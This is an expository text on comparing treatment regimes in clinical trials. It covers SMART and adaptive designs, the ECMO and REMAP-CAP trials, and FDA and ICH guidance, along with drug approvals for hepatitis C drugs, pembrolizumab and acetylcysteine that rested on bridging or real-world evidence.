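Tsiatis and Davidian (2024), in *A Generalized Logrank-type Test for Comparison of Treatment Regimes*, use a North American leukaemia trial called C9710 as their example. After the same initial chemotherapy, patients were randomised to consolidation treatment, meant to clear the remaining disease, with ATRA (a relative of vitamin A) either alone or with arsenic trioxide. Those who completed consolidation without relapsing or dying were randomised again to one of two maintenance treatments, so the trial contained four regimes.

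| Regime | Consolidation | Maintenance, if the patient gets that far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ATRA | ATRA |
| 2 | ATRA | ATRA plus two chemotherapy drugs |
| 3 | ATRA plus arsenic | ATRA |
| 4 | ATRA plus arsenic | ATRA plus two chemotherapy drugs |

Analysts have to compare these regimes carefully because one patient can provide evidence about two of them. A patient who relapses on arsenic during consolidation never reaches the second randomisation, so their care fits both regime 3 and regime 4.

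Suppose a trial with this design enrols 400 patients and 200 get arsenic. Forty of them relapse or die during consolidation. Half of the other 160 get ATRA maintenance, and 20 of those 80 later relapse or die. An analyst who counts everyone whose care fits regime 3 finds 60 failures among 120 patients, or 50%. That rate is too high because the count includes all 40 early failures but only half of the 160 patients who got through consolidation.

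Importance sampling corrects this by weighting each patient by one over the probability of receiving their treatments. That probability was ½ for the early failures, so they count twice. It was ¼ for patients who went through both randomisations, so they count four times. The estimated failure rate is then (40 × 2 + 20 × 4)/400 = 40%, which matches the true rate, since 20% fail early and a quarter of the remaining 80% fail later.

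Nobody has to estimate these probabilities. Tsiatis and Davidian explain that the design rules out hidden confounding of the assignments and guarantees coverage. The weights also stay small, so the 120 patients in the example have an effective sample size of 111, compared with 1.9 for the sepsis policy that Pei and colleagues tested on 500 patients.

### Joining the winners of separate trials

Thall's example of the harsh first drug showed that the best first treatment can undermine the next. A real lymphoma trial, E4494, shows a different problem. It enrolled 632 patients aged 60 or over and randomised them to standard chemotherapy with or without rituximab, an antibody. Patients who responded were then randomised again, to maintenance rituximab or no further treatment.

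Patients did better with rituximab at both stages. Three years after the start, treatment had not failed in 53% of patients who got rituximab with chemotherapy, compared with 46% of those who got chemotherapy without it. Two years after the second randomisation, the figures were 76% with maintenance rituximab and 61% without. The results for the combinations of first- and second-stage treatment are evidence against giving rituximab twice, although reading the stages as two separate trials would suggest doing so.

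| First treatment | Maintenance | No treatment failure two years after second randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy | None | 45% |
| Chemotherapy | Rituximab | 74% |
| Chemotherapy plus rituximab | None | 77% |
| Chemotherapy plus rituximab | Rituximab | 79% |

Maintenance made a large difference to patients who had not yet had rituximab and no detectable difference to those who had (P = 0.81). Two separate trials could have failed to show this contrast if everyone in the maintenance trial had started on chemotherapy alone. The percentages in the table cover only patients who responded, so they don't measure the value of a whole regime, which would also include patients whose treatment failed early.

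E4494, a SMART-type trial, was one of three trials that supported the FDA's 2006 approval of rituximab as part of first-line treatment for this lymphoma. But the agency approved adding the drug to chemotherapy, based on the first-stage comparison. The label mentions the second randomisation but gives no maintenance schedule for this disease. Rules for adjusting hepatitis C treatment to a patient's early response did reach labels, but not through SMART-type trials.

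Guidance on adaptive trials mostly does not apply to a SMART. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators agree common guidelines, has drafted one, which the FDA published as *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025). The draft defines an adaptive design as one that allows planned changes to the trial based on interim analysis of participants' data. A SMART with a fixed protocol makes no such changes, and repeatedly randomising the same patient is not among the draft's five types of adaptation.

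### Problems in practice

Thall helped to design a SMART that his colleagues nicknamed "The Scramble". Between 1998 and 2006 it enrolled 150 men with advanced prostate cancer and randomised them among four drug combinations. Every eight weeks, doctors checked whether the cancer had spread and measured PSA, a protein in the blood that tracks it. If PSA had fallen by at least 40% and the cancer had not advanced, the treatment counted as a success and the man stayed on the same drugs. Otherwise it counted as a failure, and he switched to one of the other three combinations, chosen at random. A second success in a row on the same drugs required an 80% fall in PSA and counted as overall success. Two failures ended the treatment.

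There are twelve regimes, each made up of a first combination and a replacement to use if the first fails. About 37 men started on each combination, so even if it had failed in all of them, only about a dozen could have switched to any particular replacement. The investigators meant the results to suggest hypotheses for a larger trial.

Forty-seven men did not complete the treatment their regime called for. The first analyses treated them as dropouts whose leaving was unrelated to their prognosis. Thall later asked the lead oncologist about each case and learned that doctors had stopped treating 35 of the men because their cancer was progressing or their side effects were severe. The doctors were following a rule so routine that nobody had thought to put it in the protocol, so randomising the men had not been enough to establish which regimes were being compared. The statisticians rewrote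 the regimes to include the rule, scored side effects along with response and used weights to allow for the 12 true dropouts.

Size is a further obstacle. START, a later trial in kidney cancer, compared six two-stage regimes in a planned 240 patients, with about 32 expected to complete both stages of each regime. Thall calculated that conventional tests between every pair of regimes would have required 1,833 patients and more than 13 years. The investigators settled for picking a promising regime, which is a lower standard than the substantial evidence the FDA requires. A SMART is impossible when patients or doctors don't regard the options at each randomisation as equally acceptable. Treatment of oesophageal cancer at Thall's hospital could in theory follow 288 regimes, but doctors there considered most of the choices settled.

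START was also adaptive. After 120 patients, the investigators would stop any regime that had more than a 90% probability of being at least three months short of the best.

### Looking early, dropping arms and changing plans

The most common adaptation is stopping early. If investigators test a useless drug once at the usual 5% level, they have a 5% chance of a false positive. If they test at five equally spaced points and stop the first time P falls below 0.05, the chance rises to about 14%, and with ten tests it rises to about 19%. They can bring the overall chance back to 5% by setting stricter thresholds. One common scheme for five tests sets the threshold at about 0.000005 for the first and 0.04 for the last, so an early result must be overwhelming to end the trial.

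Stopping early also exaggerates the benefit, since a trial is more likely to stop when chance has favoured the drug. Statisticians can correct for this, but a shorter trial still collects less safety data.

Investigators may also start with several doses and drop those that do worse at an interim analysis. The selected dose tends to look better than it is, for the same reason that the best of many learned policies does. Under the FDA's E20 draft, the final analysis has to account for this selection, even when the investigators chose the dose using an early marker instead of the main outcome.

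In both cases a statistician can calculate the false-positive rate because the plan states what the investigators will do with every possible interim result. If investigators decide only after seeing a disappointing result to enrol more patients, switch the main outcome or concentrate on a subgroup, nobody can say what they would have done with a different result, so the error rate is unknown. It is probably higher than the nominal rate, since people seldom change a trial that is going well. Even a planned change can raise the false-positive rate if the analysis ignores it. According to the draft, adjusting the sample size to the interim effect can more than double the rate under ordinary methods.

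### Steering patients towards the better arm

Response-adaptive randomisation changes the odds of assignment during the trial, so that new patients are more likely to get whichever treatment is ahead. This appeals to patients, but it can create confounding in a randomised trial. In the invented example below, the drug has no effect, and mortality in both groups falls from 50% to 30% midway through the trial because general care improves. By then, the computer is assigning 80% of new patients to the drug because early patients on it happened to do better.

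| | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| First half | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Second half | 48 of 160 (30%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Whole trial | 98 of 260 (38%) | 62 of 140 (44%) |

The drug seems to prevent more than six deaths per hundred patients because most of the people who got it enrolled when care was better. Enrolment date confounds the comparison, as severity of illness did in the invented hospital, but the date is always recorded, so analysts can compare patients within each period. The FDA's E20 draft describes one approach, which is to change the odds only once or a few times and combine the results from each period using weights fixed in advance.

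Unequal assignment also reduces precision. A two-arm trial that splits patients 80 to 20 needs about 56% more patients to estimate the difference between the arms as precisely as one that splits them equally.

### The newborn ECMO trial

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) passes blood through an artificial lung outside the body. In the early 1980s, doctors at the University of Michigan believed it saved newborns with failing lungs, most of whom would otherwise die. They wanted a randomised trial that would give as few babies as possible the treatment they thought was worse.

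The trial used the randomised play-the-winner rule, which works like drawing balls from an urn. The urn starts with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional treatment. Each baby gets the treatment on the ball drawn, and the ball goes back. If a baby survives on ECMO or dies on conventional treatment, an ECMO ball is added to the urn. Otherwise, a ball for conventional treatment is added.

The first baby got ECMO and survived, and the second got conventional treatment and died. The urn then held three ECMO balls and one conventional ball, and each further success made ECMO more likely for the next baby. The remaining ten babies all got ECMO and survived, so the results published in 1985 compared eleven survivors on ECMO with a single control patient, who had died.

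The rule worked as its designers intended, but it left only one baby on conventional treatment, and that baby died. At 95% confidence, a single death is compatible with any survival rate under conventional treatment up to 95%. If that baby was sicker than the others, there was no second control to balance the comparison. Statisticians also disagreed about how to calculate a P value. If treatment made no difference to who lived, and all twelve assignments were draws from the urn, the chance that every survivor would have got ECMO is 5.1%. A standard test that ignores the urn gives 8.3%.

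Few doctors outside the field accepted the Michigan result. A trial in Boston randomised babies until four had died in one group, at which point 4 of 10 had died on conventional treatment and none of 9 on ECMO. The doctors then gave ECMO to every baby who followed. A British trial later randomised 185 babies in equal proportions and reported in 1996 that 30 of 93 had died in the ECMO group and 54 of 92 in the conventional group. The Michigan doctors had been right about ECMO, but their trial had convinced so few people that two more trials assigned 102 babies to conventional treatment, and 58 of them died.

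### REMAP-CAP

A platform trial tests many treatments under one master protocol, and investigators add and drop arms for years. RAPS's *FDA revises master protocol guidance with new section on basket trials* describes the FDA's ongoing revisions to its draft guidance on such protocols. REMAP-CAP, a platform trial for intensive care patients with severe pneumonia, uses response-adaptive randomisation as the ECMO trial did, but with far more patients and more safeguards. It can randomise the same patient to an antibiotic, a steroid and an antiviral at once. In the Covid-19 analyses, the investigators adjusted for the two-week period in which each patient enrolled and declared a treatment superior only if its probability of being better exceeded 99%.

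Tocilizumab and sarilumab, two drugs that block an inflammatory signal, had passed that threshold by early 2021. Of 395 patients who got either drug, 27% died in hospital, compared with 36% of 397 controls. The control group was large enough for a sound comparison, and most guidelines soon recommended the drugs.

The steroid part of the trial tested a simple treatment rule of giving hydrocortisone only while the patient was in shock. Other patients got a fixed seven-day course or no steroid. In June 2020 a separate British trial found that another steroid saved lives, and the REMAP-CAP investigators stopped randomising because they could no longer justify withholding steroids. At that point the fixed course had a 93% probability of being better than no steroid, and the shock rule had an 80% probability. Neither reached 99%, so the investigators did not declare either strategy superior.

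REMAP-CAP's results have also contradicted evidence from records. A 2014 analysis of about 29,000 hospital patients with influenza linked oseltamivir and similar antivirals to lower mortality. Thomas (2026), in *Critical Care Trials 2026*, lists oseltamivir as ineffective and probably harmful in critically ill patients, based on the trial's results.

### What regulators ask for

In the United States, the guidance in force is the FDA's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics*, dated November 2019 according to MedPath's *ICH Releases Draft E20 Guideline on Adaptive Clinical Trial Designs*. The E20 draft would give regulators worldwide a common version. ICH endorsed it for consultation in June 2025 but did not finalise it at its meeting a year later. The only guideline finalised there was an annex on good clinical practice, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International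 Council for Harmonisation*. For the November 2026 meeting, the only adopted guideline named in a notice in GMP Publishing's *ICH* is one on stability testing. Existing regional guidance remains valid until ICH agrees a final text.

Under the FDA's E20 draft, companies should specify the adaptation rule before the trial starts, including the number and timing of interim analyses. The monitoring committee should be free to depart from the rule, provided the statistical method stays valid when it does. For example, if two doses work equally well but the higher one has an unexpected side effect, the committee could pick the lower. Companies must also justify using an adaptive design at all. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported industry complaints that this takes more effort than defending an ordinary trial. It does take more effort, but an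 adaptive trial can also go wrong in more ways than an ordinary one.

For complicated designs, no formula gives the false-positive rate, so companies have to simulate the trial on a computer. They run the simulation many times, assuming the drug does nothing, and count how often the trial still finds that it works. The draft suggests at least 100,000 runs, enough to estimate a rate of 2.5% to within about 0.1 percentage points. With 1,000 runs, the margin would be about 1 percentage point. Simulation cannot cover every combination of dropout, enrolment and background mortality, so regulators expect a stronger justification for designs that depend on it. Thall calls simulation an ethical necessity for complex trials because it is better for simulated patients to die than real ones.

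Regulators also restrict who may see interim results. If doctors in the trial learn that a drug is doing badly, they may stop enrolling patients or enrol different ones, and no analysis can undo that. Normally only an independent committee and its statisticians see the results by treatment group. The adaptation itself can also reveal interim results, because anyone who knows the formula for the new sample size can work backwards from that size to the interim effect. *FDA´s Advice for Sponsors of Adaptive Design Clinical Trials* reports the agency's suggestion to tell hospitals only that enrolment has not reached its target, and not what the new target is.

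### Bayesian trials and borrowed data

REMAP-CAP's 99% threshold is Bayesian. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what was known before the trial, and updates it with the trial's data. The FDA issued draft guidance on such analyses in January 2026, summarised in its *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026). *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) condenses the guidance into three expectations: a stated probability that counts as success, a justified prior with safeguards on outside data, and an advance check of how the design would perform.

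A prior can bring past records into a randomised trial. Suppose records put mortality under standard care at 50%, and the company's prior gives them the weight of 100 patients. Care has since improved, and 18 of the trial's 50 controls die (36%), the same rate as with the new drug. Pooling the records with the controls gives 68 deaths in 150, or 45%. The drug now appears to prevent nine deaths per hundred patients, but only because the records predate the improvement in care.

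Regulators have not fully agreed on how strictly to guard against this. The E20 draft published by the FDA would require companies that borrow data to control the chance of false positives, simulate conflicts between the prior and the trial, and examine the trial's results with no borrowing. The draft favours recent data and data from randomised trials, but according to a footnote, its Bayesian section is "not fully harmonized". The FDA's own draft guidance on Bayesian methods is more flexible. *FDA's Bayesian Guidance* (2026), from Cytel, a company that designs trials, quotes the agency as writing that tying success to a conventional false-positive rate "may not be applicable or appropriate" when a trial borrows. Holding the rate at its usual level whatever the truth would cancel most of what borrowing gains. With the more flexible approach, however, the case for the drug rests partly on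 whether the old patients resemble the new ones.

### Randomising several times a day

A SMART randomises each patient two or three times. A micro-randomised trial may do so hundreds of times, which suits brief, mild treatments such as phone messages. In HeartSteps, 44 adults used an app for six weeks. Five times a day, the app had a 60% chance of sending a suggestion to be active. A suggestion increased steps over the next half hour by about 14% on average compared with no suggestion, a borderline result (P = 0.06). The effect was much larger at the start and faded over time.

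Because the app's designers set the probabilities, anyone can later use the data to evaluate a rule the trial didn't test, such as sending suggestions only in the afternoon. To estimate the effect over the next half hour, the analysis weights each moment when the app sent a suggestion by 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 and each moment when it sent none by 1/0.4 = 2.5.

Long sequences of decisions are hard to evaluate even when the randomisation probabilities are known. HeartSteps covered about 1,850 person-days. A rule of sending all five suggestions every day would match about 144 of them. A rule of sending none would match about 19, and each of those days would count 98 times. Similarly, knowing the ECMO trial's probabilities exactly did not make up for having only one control patient. Designers can limit the problem by keeping every probability away from 0 and 1. If none falls below 0.2, no single decision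 counts more than five times.

A hospital could do the same with dosing software, by randomising between neighbouring doses that its doctors consider equally acceptable. For each decision, the log would have to record the available options, the information the program used, the probability of each option at that moment, the dose the program selected and the dose the patient received. Recording the probabilities matters most if the program changes them as it learns. Both doses are needed because doctors may override the program, and an analyst who knows only what patients received would again have to guess at the doctors' reasons.

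## Dosing rules approved without a trial of the whole rule

A company can sometimes get a treatment rule into a drug's label without testing every branch of it. In May 2011 the FDA approved two hepatitis C drugs, boceprevir and telaprevir, with labels under which doctors measure the virus at set weeks and use the results to decide when to stop treatment. This approach, called response-guided therapy, is a dynamic treatment regime. The manufacturers had run large randomised trials of response-guided therapy, but the approved rules differed from the ones tested. FDA reviewers filled the gaps by using results from one group of patients to predict outcomes in another, which they called bridging.

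Hepatitis C is a viral infection that can cause severe liver scarring (cirrhosis) or liver cancer. The standard treatment in 2011 was 48 weeks of two drugs, peginterferon and ribavirin. It cured fewer than half of patients with genotype 1, the most common type in the United States, and many stopped treatment because of side effects such as anaemia and flu-like symptoms. Boceprevir and telaprevir block an enzyme that the virus needs, and patients take them with the two older drugs. Doctors consider a patient cured if a blood test finds no virus 24 weeks after treatment ends. In *FDA Transcripts Telaprevir/Boceprevir April Advisory Committee Meeting*, a liver specialist speaking for Vertex, telaprevir's manufacturer, said that more than 99% of these patients stay free of the virus.

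The approved rules also depend on how a patient responded to the older drugs. A US guideline, *An Update on Treatment of Genotype 1 Chronic Hepatitis C Virus Infection* (2011), divides patients whom those drugs failed into three groups. In relapsers, the virus disappeared during treatment and returned afterwards. In partial responders, the amount of virus fell at least a hundredfold by week 12, but some was still present at week 24. In null responders, the amount fell less than a hundredfold by week 12.

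### Boceprevir's decision table

Patients start with four weeks of the older drugs and then add boceprevir. For patients without cirrhosis, the label sets the length of treatment as follows.

| Patient | Virus at week 8 | Virus at week 24 | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never treated | Undetectable | Undetectable | Stop all three drugs at week 28 |
| Never treated | Detectable | Undetectable | Take all three drugs to week 36, then the older two to week 48 |
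| Relapser or partial responder | Undetectable | Undetectable | Stop all three drugs at week 36 |
| Relapser or partial responder | Detectable | Undetectable | Take all three drugs to week 36, then the older two to week 48 |

Patients with a viral load of 100 international units per millilitre or more at week 12 stop all three drugs, as do those with confirmed virus at week 24. Patients with cirrhosis stay on all three drugs until week 48 unless they meet either stopping rule. A result that is detectable but too low to quantify counts as detectable, so a clinic with an insensitive test could end some patients' treatment too soon.

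In the same label, the FDA states that its recommendations "differ for some subgroups from the dosing studied in the Phase 3 trials". One such subgroup is previously untreated late responders, who still have detectable virus at week 8 but not at week 24. The label recommends 32 weeks of boceprevir for them, but SPRINT-2, the trial in previously untreated patients, tested 24 weeks in its response-guided arm and 44 weeks in its fixed arm. Among late responders who completed at least 28 weeks of treatment, the cure rate was 66% (45 of 68) in the response-guided arm and 75% (55 of 73) in the fixed arm. Both arms had the same treatment up to week 28, so this is a fair randomised comparison, but the 95% confidence interval for the nine-point difference is roughly −6 to 24.

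The 32-week schedule came from RESPOND-2, a trial in relapsers and partial responders. In its response-guided arm, 79% of late responders (27 of 34) were cured, compared with 72% (29 of 40) of late responders who took boceprevir for 44 weeks. The FDA therefore gave untreated patients a schedule that had done well in patients whom the older drugs had not cured. A 2013 article, *Boceprevir dosing for late responders and null responders*, describes the role of bridging in these decisions.

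For null responders, the FDA reasoned in the opposite direction, from previously untreated patients to previously treated ones. RESPOND-2 had excluded null responders, but some patients in SPRINT-2 would presumably have become null responders on the older drugs alone. A fall in viral load of less than about threefold in the first four weeks of treatment helped to identify them. Boceprevir cured 28% of these patients (13 of 47) in the response-guided arm and 30% (11 of 37) in the fixed arm, while the older drugs alone cured none of 25. The label says nobody had studied the combination in documented null responders, and recommends 44 weeks of boceprevir if doctors decide to treat them.

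The label also changed the stopping rule. In RESPOND-2, any detectable virus at week 12 ended treatment, so a relapser with a viral load of 50 would have had to stop, whereas under the label that patient continues. RESPOND-2 could not show how such patients would fare if they continued, because all of them had to stop.

### The case for a shorter telaprevir course

Patients take telaprevir for the first 12 weeks and then continue with the older drugs alone. An early response means no detectable virus at week 4 or week 12. Under the label's table, which GlobalRPH reproduces, early responders finish at week 24 and others at week 48. Partial and null responders are treated for 48 weeks whatever their early response. The dispute was over whether relapsers could be offered the same 24-week course as untreated patients, as Vertex wanted.

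For untreated patients, the ILLUMINATE trial had tested this choice directly. Of its 540 patients, 352 had an early response. At week 20, the investigators randomised the 322 early responders who were still eligible to finish treatment at week 24 or week 48. Randomising this late kept earlier dropouts from affecting the comparison. The FDA's *Approval of INCIVEK (telaprevir)* (2011) reports cure rates of 92% for the 24-week course and 90% for the 48-week course. With about 160 patients in each group, the shorter course is unlikely to have lowered the cure rate by more than about four percentage points.

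No such trial existed for relapsers. REALIZE, the phase 3 trial in previously treated patients, planned 48 weeks of treatment in every arm, according to its *Clinical Research Report* (2010). One committee member asked why phase 3 had not tested the shorter course. An FDA reviewer replied that Vertex did not have all its phase 2 results when phase 3 began. The FDA acknowledged in briefing papers, quoted in MDedge's *FDA May See Advantages for Telaprevir Over Boceprevir*, that "there are not adequate randomized, controlled trial data" and asked the committee to consider the available evidence.

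Pravin Jadhav, an FDA reviewer, began a three-step argument to the committee by comparing trials. In REALIZE, 95% of relapsers with an early response (208 of 218) were free of the virus after 48 weeks of treatment. In an earlier, smaller trial, 94% (49 of 52) were free of it after 24 weeks. Nobody had randomised relapsers between the two durations, but the results matched the pattern in ILLUMINATE.

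Jadhav then argued that relapsers respond to interferon as well the second time as the first. He compared relapsers in REALIZE with untreated patients in another trial, ADVANCE, who later relapsed on the older drugs. The two groups' viral loads had responded similarly after four weeks. HIV is different, he said, because patients whose treatment has failed often carry resistant virus. In hepatitis C, a relapser starting again resembles an untreated patient who is going to relapse, except that the doctor already knows the relapser has relapsed once.

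The last step was to show that the 24-week course had already worked in such patients. In ADVANCE, the older drugs alone cured 44% of patients, and another 18% relapsed. In the telaprevir arm, 58% had an early response, and Jadhav calculated that 54% of the arm both had an early response and were cured. Even if that 54% included all of the 44% whom the older drugs would have cured, at least 10% of the arm were early responders who were cured by the new treatment but would not have been by the older drugs. Most of them would probably have relapsed on the older drugs, since relapsers come closest to a cure. Jadhav concluded that early response to the new treatment mattered more than the outcome of the old one.

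Vertex provided further support with a simulation of how the virus declines during treatment. Adiwijaya (2011) describes modelling meant to predict cure rates for different durations of treatment with telaprevir and the older drugs.

One committee member, Ellenberg, objected that Jadhav had treated the 54% and the 44% as exact. In another trial they might have been 49% and 48%, with almost no gap between them. With about 360 patients in each arm, the ten-point gap has a margin of error of about seven points, so it was probably real but could have been much smaller.

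Even if the percentages were exact, the argument would not show that nearly all relapsers with an early response can stop at week 24. Suppose 76% of future relapsers in ADVANCE had an early response, as relapsers did in REALIZE. Future relapsers with an early response would then make up about 14% of the telaprevir arm. About 4% of the arm had an early response but were not cured. If all of those patients were future relapsers, the cure rate among future relapsers with an early response would be only about 70%. That is unlikely, but ruling it out requires data from the 52 relapsers who took the shorter course, and their result is compatible with a true cure rate as low as 84%.

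The FDA approved the 24-week course for relapsers, and Liu, Jadhav and colleagues (2013) later published the reasoning in *Response-guided telaprevir therapy in prior relapsers*. The decision was sensible because a longer course would have meant 24 more weeks of unpleasant drugs for every early responder, with no sign of a benefit. But 24 weeks might have been too short, in which case some patients would relapse again, possibly with resistant virus, and nobody had data on how to treat them after that.

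At the time of the committee meeting, Vertex was still reviewing its phase 3 data to decide when doctors should stop treatment. The FDA chose a rule that treatment should stop if the viral load was 1,000 or more at week 4 or 12, or if virus was confirmed at week 24. Researchers later examined this rule on data from the same phase 3 trials, according to NEJM. Such an analysis can show whether any patients above the limit were cured under the trials' own stopping rules, but it is not an independent test.

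### Pembrolizumab every six weeks

The FDA has also approved new fixed schedules on indirect evidence. The standard adult dose of pembrolizumab, an antibody that helps the immune system attack tumours, was 200 mg every three weeks. In April 2020 the agency approved 400 mg every six weeks as an alternative for all the drug's adult uses, without a trial comparing the two schedules.

The main evidence was exposure-response modelling. One model predicts how much drug will be in the blood over time, and another relates those levels to tumour response and side effects. If a new schedule keeps drug levels within the range seen in earlier patients, and outcomes vary little across that range, the new schedule should work about as well. The FDA (2020) compared the predicted levels with those observed under three schedules, ranging from 2 mg per kilogram every three weeks to 10 mg per kilogram every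 two weeks.

A simplified calculation, which assumes that half of the drug leaves the body every 22 days, shows why both ends of this range mattered. The three-week and six-week schedules give the same amount per week, so the average level is the same. But once levels have settled, the six-week schedule has a peak about a third higher and a trough (the level just before the next dose) about a third lower. Patients on 10 mg per kilogram had tolerated much higher peaks, and a 70-kilogram patient on 2 mg per kilogram every three weeks would have almost the same trough as one on the six-week schedule.

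Drug levels can mislead, as haemoglobin levels did in kidney disease. Sicker cancer patients tend to clear antibodies faster, so low levels are associated with poor survival even if a larger dose would not help. Comparing groups randomised to different doses avoids this problem. Trials of pembrolizumab had shown similar results with 2 and 10 mg per kilogram.

The FDA rejected the six-week schedule in February 2020. By April it also had early results from KEYNOTE-555, a study in which everyone took the drug every six weeks. Tumours responded in 39% of the first 44 melanoma patients (95% confidence interval 24% to 55%). The study was small and had no comparison group, so it could have revealed a serious failure but could not show that the two schedules were equally good. Meanwhile, the Covid-19 pandemic had made it more valuable to reduce hospital visits. The agency granted accelerated approval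 more than five months before its deadline and warned that continued approval might depend on a confirmatory trial.

In December 2022 the FDA issued final guidance on changing the dosing schedules of pembrolizumab and similar antibodies. Al-Faruque (2022) reports in *FDA finalizes PK-based dosing guidance for PD-1/PD-L1 inhibitors* that companies should build the model on data from all the approved patient groups and a wide range of doses. Under the guidance, the new schedule's average drug level or trough should be no more than 20% below that of the reference schedule, and its peak no more than 25% above the reference peak. In the simplified calculation, the six-week schedule meets the limit for the average but not those for the trough and the peak. The case for this schedule therefore depends on evidence that patients do well with a wider range of drug levels, which the earlier dose comparisons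 provided.

### Acetylcysteine in two bags instead of three

Acetylcysteine is the antidote for paracetamol (acetaminophen) overdose. The traditional regimen uses three intravenous bags and gives half of the total dose in the first hour. This rapid initial infusion often causes reactions that resemble an allergy, such as flushing, wheezing and low blood pressure. The usual two-bag regimen gives the same total dose but spreads the first two-thirds over four hours, which cuts the initial rate to a third.

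In November 2024 the FDA approved a two-bag regimen for Acetadote. According to the agency's list of approvals that used real-world evidence, the manufacturer submitted a cohort study of medical charts from three Danish centres, along with published observational studies. Together, these showed similar effectiveness and fewer reactions. The FDA counted the records towards substantial evidence of effectiveness because randomised trials were "deemed unethical and impractical".

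It is debatable whether a trial would have been unethical. British researchers had already randomised 222 overdose patients in a trial that compared the traditional regimen with a shorter, gentler one, and published the results in 2014. That was enough patients to detect a difference in reactions, which are common. The claim that a trial was impractical is easier to defend, because severe liver damage is rare in patients treated early, and a trial showing that two bags protect the liver as well as three would have to be very large.

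The comparison was also less exposed to confounding by indication than most. A hospital usually adopts one regimen for all its overdose patients, so doctors have less opportunity to give sicker patients a different one. The main danger is that patients or care changed between the periods when the two regimens were used. A change in how soon patients reached hospital could distort the results for liver damage, but it is less likely to explain the fall in reactions, since a slower infusion should cause fewer of them anyway.

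### What the approved rules have in common

Companies seldom publicise the proposals the FDA rejects, so we cannot tell from the approved cases alone which features persuaded the agency. But the approvals share some features that we can check against cases that went wrong.

Each approval had a biological reason to expect the untested part of the rule to behave like the tested part. Interferon response persisted between courses, antibody levels followed a predictable curve, and the total dose of antidote stayed the same. But understanding how a drug works is not enough, because doctors understood how erythropoietin raises haemoglobin, and aiming for higher haemoglobin levels still harmed patients.

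The approved rules also stayed close to treatment that patients had already received. Boceprevir for 32 weeks lies between the 24 and 44 weeks tested in SPRINT-2, and pembrolizumab levels stayed roughly within the range seen at other doses. Telaprevir's short course halved treatment for relapsers, but previously untreated patients had already followed it. Similarity between patients was as important as similarity between schedules, and harder to judge. Among early responders with cirrhosis in ILLUMINATE, the cure rate was 67% (12 of 18) with 24 weeks of treatment and 92% (11 of 12) with 48. Chance could easily explain this difference in such small groups (P ≈ 0.19), but the FDA still advised that previously untreated patients with cirrhosis might benefit from the longer course. It also chose longer treatment for cirrhosis in the boceprevir label, accepting weaker evidence for lengthening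 treatment than it wanted for shortening it.

Hepatitis C had an unusually good marker. A blood test within weeks predicted who would be cured, and another test 24 weeks after treatment confirmed the cure. With acetylcysteine, doctors see reactions within hours and signs of liver damage within days. Pembrolizumab had a weaker marker, because drug levels are easy to measure but are by themselves a poor guide to survival. A marker can respond quickly and be easy to measure but still be unreliable, as haemoglobin is. The sepsis policies have no dependable early marker.

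Most of these changes also had a modest aim. The shorter telaprevir course, six-weekly pembrolizumab and two-bag acetylcysteine were meant to preserve the benefit of an established treatment while reducing its burden on patients. Boceprevir's longer schedules were meant to cure more people, but SPRINT-2, a randomised trial, had already shown that adding the drug raised the cure rate from 38% to between 63% and 66%. By contrast, the estimate that the AI Clinician's policy would more than halve deaths from sepsis was based only on past records.

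## Real-world evidence in drug applications

The FDA's drug centre maintains a list called *CDER Drug Approvals that Used Real-World Evidence*, which includes the Danish charts behind acetylcysteine's two-bag regimen. Some records on the list, including those charts, counted towards the substantial evidence that a drug works. Others were confirmatory evidence, which supports a separate trial. In 2025, for example, the FDA extended the approval of osilodrostat, a drug that lowers the hormone cortisol, from Cushing's syndrome caused by a pituitary tumour to Cushing's syndrome of any cause. The original controlled trial was the main evidence. It was supported by a study of French medical records, a small Japanese trial and the fact that the drug blocks cortisol production whatever the cause of the excess.

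Medical records can also supply safety data. When UCB proposed a new loading dose of the epilepsy drug lacosamide for children, the agency inferred effectiveness from existing data but wanted more evidence of safety, which medical records provided. The least contentious use of records is within a randomised trial. One of the trials behind tocilizumab's approval for Covid-19 randomly assigned patients to receive the drug or not, and took its main outcome, death within 28 days, from national death records.

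In 2025, the FDA approved Onapgo, which delivers apomorphine through a pump to treat advanced Parkinson's disease, using safety data that it considered necessary for approval but too limited to include in the label. Few patients in the drug's trials had taken high doses for long, so the company collected records from Britain, France, Spain and the Netherlands. It found no documented serious adverse events among 63 patients from these sources and 11 from trials. Zero events in 74 patients would normally put the true rate below about 4% with 95% confidence. But people with advanced Parkinson's disease often fall or catch pneumonia, so a year or more without one serious event suggests that the records missed some.

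### Records as evidence that a drug works

Tacrolimus stops the immune system from rejecting a transplanted organ. Doctors had given it to lung recipients for years before the FDA approved that use in 2021, based partly on data from a registry that covers transplants across the United States. About nine in ten adults who left hospital on tacrolimus and a standard companion drug were alive with a working graft a year later. The patients were not randomised, but the relevant comparison was with no immunosuppression, where a transplanted lung almost always fails. Differences between patients, hospitals or decades could not plausibly produce so large a gap. The same registry would be much weaker evidence that tacrolimus works better than cyclosporine, an older alternative, because doctors had reasons for choosing between the two.

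Most drugs have less obvious effects, so a company without a randomised control group usually has to find an external control, a comparison group from outside the trial. Emapalumab treats macrophage activation syndrome, a dangerous immune overreaction that can complicate Still's disease, a rheumatic condition. In two studies without control groups, 39 patients received the drug after steroids had failed, and 21 (54%) had a complete response. The plan was to show that the true rate exceeded 40%. If the true rate were exactly 40%, the chance of 21 or more complete responses would be 5.6%, so the result narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold. With 22 responses, the chance would have been 2.8%.

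The FDA advised the company, Swedish Orphan Biovitrum, to find a control group. The company collected charts from nine centres in North America and Europe for patients whose disease had also resisted high-dose steroids, and compared these patients with the 39. The FDA acknowledged some limitations but found the groups similar enough. The charts were consistent with what doctors already knew, that such patients seldom recover completely without further effective treatment. The FDA could therefore compare the drug's response rate with the rate without the drug, instead of with the 40% threshold, which had been an assumption. A response rate of 54% is impressive if the rate without the drug is close to zero, even if it's not clearly above 40%. The drug also had confirmatory evidence from a closely related disease, and the FDA approved the new use in June 2025.

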